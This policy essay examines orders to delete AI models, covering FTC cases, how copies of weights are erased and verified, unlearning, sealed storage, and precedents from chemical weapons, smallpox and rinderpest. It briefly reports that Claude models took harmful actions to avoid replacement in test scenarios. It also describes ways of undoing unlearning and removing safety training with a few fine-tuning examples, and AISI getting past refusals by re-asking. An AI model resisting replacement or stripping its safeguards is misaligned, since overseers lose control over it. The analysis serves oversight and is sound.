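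Kaminski objects that putting a value on the data would undo one of deletion's main advantages, that nobody has to put a price on a loss of privacy. A court could reduce this problem by presuming that the model must be deleted unless the developer shows that it would perform about as well without the data. The developer knows far more about the model's training than the FTC does, and could test this by training small versions with and without the disputed data.

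This test works poorly for dangerous models, because their danger may come from lawful data and the scale of training. For these models, it is better to compare deletion with the next harshest measure, keeping the weights offline and secure.

### Users and downstream products

Deleting a general-purpose model can harm organisations that did nothing wrong. Suppose a developer trained a model partly on stolen medical records, and a school, a translation agency and a hospital all depend on software built with it. Deleting the model would disable the software all three use, although none of them had seen the records. If the developer had a newer model ready to sell, it might lose less than its customers would. Lee criticises algorithmic disgorgement on both grounds, arguing that it often does the wrongdoer little harm and can burden people with no connection to the offence.

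An order to destroy a model may not reach copies that customers already hold. The Everalbum order binds the company, its successors, and people who know of the order and act in concert with the company. It apparently would not cover an independent customer that had already received the model. Rite Aid had to ask others to delete their copies but could not compel them to do so. A customer that uses a hosted model may therefore lose a harmless service, while a customer with its own copy keeps the model the company was ordered to destroy.

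Lee accepts that an egregious offence or a very large potential harm could justify deletion, but thinks many cases will involve neither. She wants regulators to ask whether a remedy responds to the actual harm and how it affects everyone in the supply chain. A regulator could, for example, give the hospital time to move to another model while the developer blocked requests about the stolen records. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, such a delay might be too dangerous, and the regulator would have to accept more disruption.

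### The case for deletion as a deterrent

Defenders of the FTC's approach reply that disproportionate losses are useful because a company that expects a small penalty may break the law and pay it. The agency often cannot impose any penalty for a first offence. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* notes that Everalbum owed nothing unless it later broke the order. Two former FTC commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, promoted deletion as a deterrent, and Kaminski suggests that they may have been building a replacement for the money remedies the agency lost in a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. That would explain why the FTC used deletion more often after 2021, but not where the idea came from, because the Cambridge Analytica order came before the ruling.

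A simple calculation supports the defenders. Suppose that unlawful data would add $50 million to the value of a model worth $300 million in total, and that the company expects a one-in-five chance of getting caught. The expected cost of each possible penalty is:

| Penalty | Cost if caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fine equal to WW's | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Loss of the unlawful gain | $50 million | $10 million |
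| Deletion of the whole model | $300 million | $60 million |

Only deleting the whole model would cost the company more than the $50 million it expects to gain, so a proportionate remedy would leave it better off, on average, for breaking the law. A fine of more than $250 million would also deter the company, without taking the model away from users, but Congress would have to give the FTC the power to impose it.

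The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities. A company chooses whether to deceive its users, but it may not know that a model can break into hardened systems until the model has been trained and tested. The threat of deletion could make developers more careful about what they train, but it could also make them reluctant to look for dangerous abilities or report them. Regulators depend heavily on developers' own tests to learn about these abilities.

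### Clarifai and the OkCupid photos

Deletion is also a weak deterrent if it comes after the model has earned most of its money. In September 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that OkCupid also handed over demographic and location data, placed no restrictions on their use, and concealed the sharing for years. The sharing broke OkCupid's privacy policy, which promised not to share personal information with unrelated companies without giving users a chance to opt out.

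The FTC filed the case with a settlement on 30 March 2026. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal information. It does not require any deletion, even of the photos. Clarifai is not a party to the order, and the FTC did not accuse the company of wrongdoing. By contrast, the FTC had made Everalbum destroy every model built with its users' faces, and had at least made Rite Aid ask other companies to delete theirs.

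Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos and data, according to a document described in Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Reuters also reports that on 16 April the company told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on the data. The FTC's complaint and settlement confirm neither deletion, and the claim about the models rests on Clarifai's statement to Trahan's office.

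Trahan welcomed the news but said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". The agency's spokesman called the matter "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats". The settlement and the Rytr decision suggest that the current FTC is less inclined to order deletion, although it did not renounce the power to do so when a company trains a model on data it obtained by deception.

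Clarifai gave its assurances eleven and a half years after the transfer of the photos. It did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

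## Whether a deletion can be complete and verified

An inspector at Clarifai could have watched the company erase particular files, but showing that no other copy existed would have been much harder. Developers routinely copy their models for reasons such as speed and protection against disk failure.

### Where the copies are

A provider ordered to destroy a hosted model would begin with the production servers, which answer customers' requests. These servers hold the weights in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so shutting down the service removes those copies. But the servers loaded the weights from files on permanent storage, probably in several data centres, and those files survive the shutdown.

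The developer will also have backups and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the partly trained model, saved at intervals so that a crash does not waste the whole run. The last few checkpoints may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and the developer could resume training from an earlier one. Researchers may have put further copies on other machines for experiments. An order that named only the released version would not cover any of these copies.

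Many developers rent their storage from a cloud company, which owns the disks and may copy data between them automatically, so the developer can't tell which disk holds its weights. A deletion order would have to cover the cloud company as well, or require the developer to get written confirmation of the deletion from it.

Models that the developer made from the original may also have its dangerous ability. A fine-tuned model has had extra training, for example on legal documents, and usually keeps most of the original's abilities. A distilled model has its own weights and may be a different size, so its file may not show where its abilities came from. A rival may also have made one without permission, by questioning the original through fraudulent accounts. The developer can list the derived models it knows about, but someone has to test each one to find out whether it has the dangerous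 ability.

### How to erase a file for good

When a person deletes a file on an ordinary computer, the machine usually just forgets where the file was and leaves the data on the disk until something else overwrites it. NIST, the US standards agency, described three more thorough methods in a July 2025 draft of its guidelines on erasing storage:

- **Clear** means overwriting every part of the device that a user can reach. This stops someone with ordinary tools from recovering the data.
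- **Purge** means making recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, while leaving the device potentially fit for reuse.
- **Destroy** means making recovery infeasible and ruining the device, for example by melting it or burning it to ash.

Overwriting is unreliable on the flash drives that data centres now use. These drives contain spare cells and move data around to even out wear, so old data can remain where the user cannot reach it. Simply damaging a drive is not reliable either. NIST warns that a laboratory may still recover data from a drive with a bullet hole through it.

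A cloud provider can't destroy a disk that also holds other customers' data, so NIST thinks cryptographic erasure may be the only workable method for cloud storage. The developer encrypts the weights before storing them and later erases them by destroying the key, which typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the file is. The encrypted file stays on the disk, but nobody can read it without the key unless they can break the encryption.

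Destroying the encryption key deletes a model only if the developer encrypted the weights from the start and destroys every copy of the key. If the developer first stored the weights unencrypted, traces of that version may remain on the disk. If it kept a spare key in a backup or left one with a third party, anyone who obtains that key can restore the model. A conventional server also has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so each machine that ran it has held a readable copy that someone with enough access could have saved.

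*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) came out in final form in September 2025. A summary by NIST (2025) mentions added guidance on when an encryption key managed by someone else may be acceptable. SNIA, a storage industry association, listed a separate standard for erasing data in cloud and virtual storage as still in development. An inspector would therefore have the least detailed guidance for the kind of storage where developers are likely to keep their weights.

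### What an inspector can confirm

An inspector can verify the deletion of a copy that the developer has declared fairly easily. They can compute the file's hash, a short code that identifies its exact contents, check it against the developer's records, and watch staff destroy the key or the disk. They can then ask the developer to try to load the model, and the attempt should fail.

Inspectors may be unable to find an undeclared copy. The NIST draft assumes that an organisation knows where its sensitive data is, and does not cover how to find it. It adds that an organisation that doesn't know this will probably lose control of some of the data. Inspectors can search disks for files whose hash matches the model's, but changing a single weight changes the hash. They can also look for very large files, but encryption hides what a file contains. Neither search would cover a disk kept at someone's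 home.

A model can be copied quickly. One with a trillion weights, at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, ordinary in a data centre, can transfer that in about 13 minutes, and a portable drive that can hold it fits in a pocket. About four and a half hours passed between Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and the shutdown of Fable, long enough to transfer 20 copies of a model this size over one such connection. The AI Act's usual 10 working days for comment would be long enough for more than a thousand copies.

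A developer can slow this down by limiting how fast data may leave the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same file would take more than nine days to transfer, and a steady flow lasting that long should be easy to notice. The text that customers receive is tiny by comparison, so the limit need not affect the service much. But the developer must have set the limit before the order arrives. A log of outgoing traffic is useful to an inspector only if nobody could have edited it.

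A search that finds nothing makes a hidden copy less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden copy, and that a search would find such a copy half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5%. A second, equally good and independent search that also found nothing would lower it to just under 3%. In practice, the second search would probably look in the same places as the first, so it would lower the chance by less.

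An inspector could learn more from people who know about a hidden copy than from another scan of the disks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) reviews the tools that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work. In its preliminary ratings, ordinary espionage and protected channels for whistleblowers face no technical obstacle, whereas securing weights and inspecting companies' security practices would take significant effort. A law could add a reward for reporting a hidden copy and a prison sentence for keeping one, so that each employee who knew of it would be a risk to the company.

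Barnett and colleagues also list models that run only on particular hardware. This would be useful for deletion, because a missed copy would be hard to run without the right machine. But they rate the technology's readiness as low, meaning it has no working prototype or important parts of it are still undefined.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

If the developer has published the weights, inspectors have no list of who holds copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

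Modified versions of open models multiply quickly. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users were increasingly publishing adapted models. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on a home computer, where no cloud company can see them. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks it unlikely that any one country could contain the spread of these models. He argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. This is a reasonable objection to a broad ban on open models, but it is less persuasive against a ban on releasing one exceptionally dangerous model, since keeping a file private is much easier than tracking down copies after release.

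Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by deleting a closed one, because they reach similar abilities soon afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up with. In Epoch's index, which combines many tests of ability, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

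Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The leading closed developers also don't release some of their most capable models, and Epoch can't score a model that has too few public results.

In July 2026, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The most capable open model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November, though AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. Safeguards hardly affected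 the testing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Later evidence points to the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of 16 October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Two weeks later, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes that developers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks. The attacks needed one click from the victim, and GLM-5.3 produced them for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

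*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) goes too far in arguing that freely available models have made it pointless to debate restrictions on Mythos. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's tests came before the large jump in ability that AISI saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Even if they do so within seven months, defenders can use that time to fix their software.

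### How long a deletion lasts

Someone can also recreate a deleted model by training it again, much as a laboratory can rebuild some viruses from a published genetic sequence. This gets cheaper every year because better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

If the computation needed for training falls to a third each year, after three years it is 1/27, or about 4%, of the original. A training run that once needed $100 million of computing would need about $3.7 million. Gomes cites an estimate from Stanford University that hardware costs also fall by about 30% a year. If this reduced training costs at the same rate, the run would cost about $1.3 million. A small company or a well-funded criminal group could by then afford computing that originally required the resources of a large company.

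The rate of threefold a year is uncertain. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and others for the effect of better methods. Ho's group studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Over three years, the range makes a large difference:

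| Computation needed halves every | Fall per year | Share of the original needed after three years | Cost of a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 17% | $17 million |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4% | $4.4 million |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 0.7% | $0.7 million |

This range may be too narrow for a dangerous ability. Ho's group measured how well models predict ordinary text, and an ability such as hacking may depend more on later, specialised training. The figures also leave out the cost of finding skilled staff and suitable data. But someone who wants only the dangerous ability does not have to rebuild the whole model.

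A ban on retraining that relies on a compute threshold also becomes less effective as the compute needed to match a given model falls. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would come under the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold is 10^26. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could match that model with fewer than 10^26 operations after about eight months, and with fewer than 10^25 in under three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise such thresholds regularly, and lower them when a model reaches a known level of ability with less compute than before. That would help, but a threshold low enough to cover every re-creation would eventually cover many harmless models too.

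Open-weight models would probably match a deleted model's hacking abilities well before retraining it became cheap. If they stayed as far behind as they are now, deleting the best closed model would keep its abilities out of general circulation for about half a year, and suspending it securely would work nearly as well. Deletion would delay the spread of an ability for longer if only one developer knew how to produce it, or if governments also stopped others from publishing equally dangerous models.

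### Removing the ability and keeping the model

Machine unlearning would avoid much of the waste of deletion if it worked reliably. In a simple version, the developer trains the model to do badly on a chosen subject, such as the handling of dangerous viruses, while keeping its earlier performance on everything else. The developer then tests whether the model has lost the ability.

Deletion is hard to verify because a model may stop showing an ability that its weights still contain. A model that had lost the ability should have to learn it again from the beginning, so researchers train the model a little more and check whether the ability returns quickly. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues found that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment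 of the weights.

Refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in place, is similarly fragile. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten specially written examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and had no access to the weights. He also cites AISI's 2025 finding that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards in minutes. Barnett and colleagues give their lowest readiness rating to models that resist harmful fine-tuning.

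A more durable method is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the data before training small language models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts, totalling 300 million tokens. They could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine may not be safe. Filtering also cannot repair an existing model, because the developer has to train a new one from scratch. It would be difficult to apply to hacking, since much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

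These results make unlearning more useful for a hosted model than for one whose weights might leak. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model, but customers of a hosted model can't unless the company offers fine-tuning. Unlearning also produces a new version without changing the original file, so the developer still has to delete the original or store it securely.

### Keeping a sealed copy

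Locking the weights away is often better than deleting them while the evidence is still in dispute. Under a sealed-retention order, the developer would encrypt one copy, store it on a machine with no network connection, and destroy all the others. It could split the key into five parts, held for instance by the developer, the regulator, a court and two independent laboratories, so that any three of them could open the file. No holder could then restore the model alone, and the file could still be opened if two parts were lost.

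Investigators may need the weights to trace copies as well as to retest the model. A hash is enough to recognise an exact duplicate of a stolen model, but investigators would normally compare the two sets of weights to show that an altered file came from the original. Destroying every copy the government controls therefore makes any remaining copies harder to identify.

Keeping the sealed copy creates a continuing risk of theft. If thieves had a 1% chance of obtaining it each year, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. But the harm from a theft shrinks over time as other people become able to build or download something similar. Security matters most in the first year or two, which is also when investigators are most likely to need the file. Once the investigators have finished, the key holders can complete the deletion by destroying their parts of the key. Destroying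 three of the five parts is enough to make the file unreadable.

Sealed retention also suits developers that object to destroying any model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model that the company has released publicly, and of those it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also conceivably have interests that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

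Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, making it the first model to go through its full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and developers can apply for access. When a company announces that it has "retired" a model, a regulator therefore can't assume that the weights have been deleted, or even that the model is out of use.

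The safety argument has some force. If a capable model behaves worse when it expects destruction, a policy of sealing models instead of erasing them could make it easier to manage. But the evidence comes from invented scenarios, and Anthropic also tries to train models to respond better to replacement. The moral argument is weaker. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes Anthropic's promise as a precedent but doubts that keeping a file does much for the model directly. Neither argument would justify keeping a model that could help someone start a pandemic if the seal might fail. Anthropic's promise makes no exception for government orders, but a court could still enforce a deletion order, and the company would have reason to ask for a sealed copy instead.

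## Precedents for destroying dangerous stocks

Governments have had to decide whether to destroy or lock away chemical weapons, the smallpox virus and the virus that causes rinderpest, a cattle disease. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have destroyed every weapon they declared, but the last authorised stocks of smallpox virus still exist, 33 years after the first date set for their destruction.

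### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Members may not develop, make, acquire or keep chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. Each government declares what it holds and where. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, check the declaration and verify the destruction. On 7 July 2023 workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, bringing the total destroyed under OPCW verification to 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023).

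The United States had declared nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia about 40,000, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, so two countries held well over 90% of the total. Even so, the American programme took more than 30 years. Nayan (2023) notes in *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States* that the country met its deadline only after several extensions. Unlike old shells full of nerve agent, which are dangerous to take apart, model weights are easy to erase, but they are hard to account for.

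Destroying the weapons doesn't stop a country from making more, and many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. The convention therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, and lists the most worrying ones in three schedules. Sarin, a nerve agent, is on the strictest schedule, and a country may make only small amounts for purposes such as medical research. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is on the loosest because manufacturers use it to make plastics. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare their plants, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them. Inspections are practical partly because chemical plants are large and stay in one place.

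The 72,304 tonnes include only what governments declared. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the treaty, and members can make false declarations. Syria joined in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack in Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people, and declared 26 sites. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations removed and destroyed all the declared weapons, according to UN Geneva (2025). Yet the Syrian government used sarin again in 2017. The OPCW had raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration, and Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reported that 19 remained unresolved in June 2025.

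By then rebels had overthrown the Assad government, and the new government had begun to let inspectors in. In May 2026 the Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and that the OPCW suspected about 100 further sites. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) adds that the cache included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Syria's new ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that his country's declaration will ever be completely accurate.

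Inspectors took more than twelve years to find these rockets, and a rocket is much easier to find than a computer file. They found them after the government began to cooperate, arranging 32 visits and handing over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

### Smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories may now keep the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a state research centre in Siberia. WHO inspects both every two years. On the latest visit to Atlanta, in April and May 2026, inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). These inspections can show that the two laboratories store the virus safely, but they cannot rule out stocks elsewhere.

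WHO originally set 1993 as the date for destroying the smallpox virus stocks, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996 its member states moved the date to June 1999, but they later let the laboratories keep the virus temporarily for research. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that in 2011 the member states reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed but set no date. In 2024 they wanted the research to continue, according to WHO's *Progress reports*.

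Supporters of destroying the smallpox virus argue that any store of it might leak. Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people it infected, and the last case, a fatal one in Birmingham in 1978, came from a laboratory. Keeping the virus also makes riskier experiments possible. Global Health Watch's *4.09 Smallpox eradication* describes governments' "grave concern" in 2005 at American plans to genetically engineer it.

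Supporters of keeping the stocks want better drugs and tests in case smallpox returns from a hidden source. WHO's advisory committee considered this argument in 2018. Most members thought that developing safer vaccines required live virus only for studies already approved, and the committee was divided about diagnostic tests. Most members wanted to keep the virus for developing antiviral drugs. The United States had just approved the first such drug, tecovirimat, and the committee wanted another that worked differently. Research on the virus has also helped in outbreaks of mpox, a related disease.

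Russia approved another drug, NIOCH-14, in 2022, but in November 2024 the committee recommended that both laboratories continue to develop more. Each new drug may be worth having, but there will always be another to develop, so "until the research is finished" is a weak deadline. An order to keep a model's weights under seal could be extended indefinitely in the same way. The order should therefore set a date for destroying the encryption key, and a court should be able to postpone that date only for a stated reason.

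In 2014, government staff in Bethesda, Maryland, found old vials in an unused part of a storage room while preparing to move a laboratory. Some were labelled "variola", the scientific name for the smallpox virus. They appeared to date from the 1950s, according to CIDRAP's *Decades-old smallpox samples turn up in federal lab*. WHO counted 16 suspect vials, six of which contained live virus. Scientists sequenced the virus, identified a previously unknown strain, and destroyed all the specimens in front of witnesses.

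The United States hosted one of the two authorised stores of smallpox virus, and for decades it also had vials of the virus elsewhere on its territory without knowing. Nobody appears to have hidden them. A developer could likewise forget a backup and swear in good faith that it had deleted a model, so a penalty for lying would not be enough to find every copy.

In January 2018, scientists at the University of Alberta published a paper on how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, using the genetic sequence of a virus found in a Mongolian horse in 1976. The company Tonix paid for the work because it hoped to make a smallpox vaccine. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) argues that the plan was weak both scientifically and commercially. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*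 (2018), two of the scientists, Noyce and Evans, acknowledge that any method for assembling horsepox could also produce smallpox, and conclude that locking up the known stocks is no longer enough to secure a virus.

Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, replies that the paper did not greatly change the likelihood of smallpox returning. This is plausible, because researchers had already built poliovirus from its sequence in 2002. The horsepox experiment showed that the same could be done with a much larger virus. WHO recommendations prohibit attempts to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and bar any laboratory other than the two repositories from holding more than 20% of its genome. Each country has to put these recommendations into its own law or guidelines.

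The possibility of synthesising the virus supports arguments both for and against destroying the stocks. Destroying them might give what the essay *Killing a Killer* calls "an illusion of security" if a hostile laboratory could rebuild the virus. However, scientists would lose less by destroying the stocks if a friendly laboratory could also rebuild it.

### Rinderpest

Rinderpest killed 80–90% of the cattle in herds with no immunity. The last outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and in 2011 the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) declared the world free of the disease. Farmers no longer vaccinate against it, so the virus could spread quickly if it escaped from a laboratory. The two organisations asked laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to an approved high-security site.

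*Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era* (Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues, 2013) found that 44 laboratories in 35 countries held rinderpest virus in 2011. The number of institutes holding it fell to 27 by 2015 and 14 by 2021. In 2025 WOAH counted 12, eight of them approved. Offering to store samples probably helped, because a laboratory could give up its virus without destroying it.

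Countries had difficulty counting their rinderpest samples even when they had little reason to lie. In the 2011 survey, 14 national veterinary authorities claimed complete inventories, but 43% of them had missed types of virus that their own laboratories reported. *Identifying and Reducing Remaining Stocks of Rinderpest Virus* (Hamilton, Visser and colleagues, 2015) describes a country that reported no stocks in 2014 and then discovered some. *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that several institute directors did not know exactly what they had in storage.

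Budke and colleagues also report that scientists at an approved institute found rinderpest in a sample of a different virus. Staff had probably contaminated the sample in the late 1990s, while working with both viruses. The institute checked everything it had handled in that period and destroyed the contaminated samples. AI models derived from a dangerous model need similar checks.

Institutes approved to hold rinderpest virus must share their inventories, report every year, accept inspections at their own expense and get permission before they work with the virus. WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), a draft resolution from May, would approve eight institutes for another three years and require them to work towards keeping only vaccines and the material needed to make them. The system is weaker outside the approved institutes, as two of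 the six unapproved holders had no plans in 2021 to destroy or transfer their stocks.

Some scientists objected that destroying the samples would also destroy information. The Pirbright Institute, a British animal-disease laboratory, therefore recorded each virus's full genetic sequence before destroying it. *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates* (King, Rajko-Nenow and colleagues, 2020) reports the sequences of 51 different wild viruses and several vaccine strains. Pirbright destroyed the last of its more than 2,500 samples on 14 June 2019, according to the institute's *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019).

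The sequences go into public databases. King and colleagues chose this method partly so that scientists could recreate the viruses if needed, but anyone else with the right skills could recreate them too. *Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases* notes the irony that the advances that made destruction easier to accept may also have made rinderpest more likely to return. Keeping sequences instead of live virus still seems sensible, because Michael Baron, a rinderpest expert at Pirbright, thought the biggest risk was an accidental escape, which can't happen with a sequence in a database.

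A model's weights are more like the rinderpest virus's genetic sequence than a vial of the virus. The rinderpest genome has 15,882 bases, each one of four chemical letters, so it would fit in a file of about 4 kilobytes. Turning that file into a virus takes a laboratory and considerable skill, whereas weights are ready to run. Under a "sequence and destroy" policy for AI, a developer would therefore have to delete the weights but could keep the model's test results and records of its answers. Researchers would lose more than they did with rinderpest, because they could no longer ask the model anything new. The training code and data would also need protection, because they could be used to rebuild the model.

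### What made destruction possible

Destruction is easier when few people hold the dangerous thing, when it is bulky, when others can detect its production, and when the holders have agreed to inspection. The weights of an unpublished frontier model meet only some of these conditions:

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Smallpox | Rinderpest | Unpublished model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Yes: two states had most of the declared stock | Yes: two authorised laboratories | Not at first: 44 laboratories in 2011 | Usually: the developer, its cloud provider and perhaps some partners |
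| Physical bulk | Yes: thousands of tonnes | No: a few vials are enough | No: a few vials are enough | No: a pocket-sized drive is enough |
| Detectable production | Largely, for big plants | Difficult | Difficult | Partly: training needs a large data centre, but copying does not |
| Agreed inspection | Yes: OPCW | Yes, at the two laboratories | Yes, at approved institutes | No general system for counting copies |

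The comparison with these stocks breaks down once a developer publishes the weights.

Governments can't make model weights bulky, but they can create an inspection system. AISI and CAISI already test what some models can do, by agreement with developers, but they don't check how many copies exist. A national law could require each frontier developer to keep a register of its copies and let inspectors audit it long before any deletion order. Other countries would need to adopt similar rules, because a developer abroad could otherwise keep an equally dangerous model.

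Whether a stock is destroyed also depends on how much its holders want to keep it. The US government called its chemical stockpile obsolete, and Hamilton and colleagues thought rinderpest samples had minimal research value. The smallpox laboratories still had research to do and have kept the virus. A frontier model may be its developer's most valuable product, so the developer would probably resist destroying it, at least until it had a better one to sell.

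## Licensing the users of a restricted model

A developer can keep a dangerous model in use by supplying it only to people who have passed a check. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this with models that are good at hacking. Each company lifts some of its safeguards for security professionals once it has checked who they are and what they do. Their programmes have most of the parts a public user licence would need, but the companies make the decisions, sometimes with the US government approving the list of partners. A successful applicant gets a contract whose terms the company can change.

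### From structured access to checks on users

The researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access in 2022 as a way for developers to enforce their rules, monitor how people use a model and cut off their access. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that structured access is a decision about how to release a model and does not settle who should be able to use it.

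Know-your-customer checks address part of that question. Banks use them against money laundering, and some researchers want cloud companies to use them on customers who train large models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers applying the same checks to people who use a finished model. A cloud company checking customers before a training run deals with large, identifiable firms and long jobs. A company that offers a finished model receives a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by software, and an attacker can spread the work over several accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore check the user or organisation once and attach permissions to the account.

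### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and reports that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model for defensive work, including penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

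On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including some in healthcare, power and water. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to share out scarce access, but it favours the company that makes hospital software over a hospital that uses it. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools, far more than it could select individually.

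The company also had a Cyber Verification Program, which security teams could apply to join. It originally covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Glasswing members moved into the top tier.

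Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because its survey covered only some partners. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says the figures come from 33 reports. The total suggests that approved users did a lot of useful work, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws they fixed, or how many they would have found with a public model.

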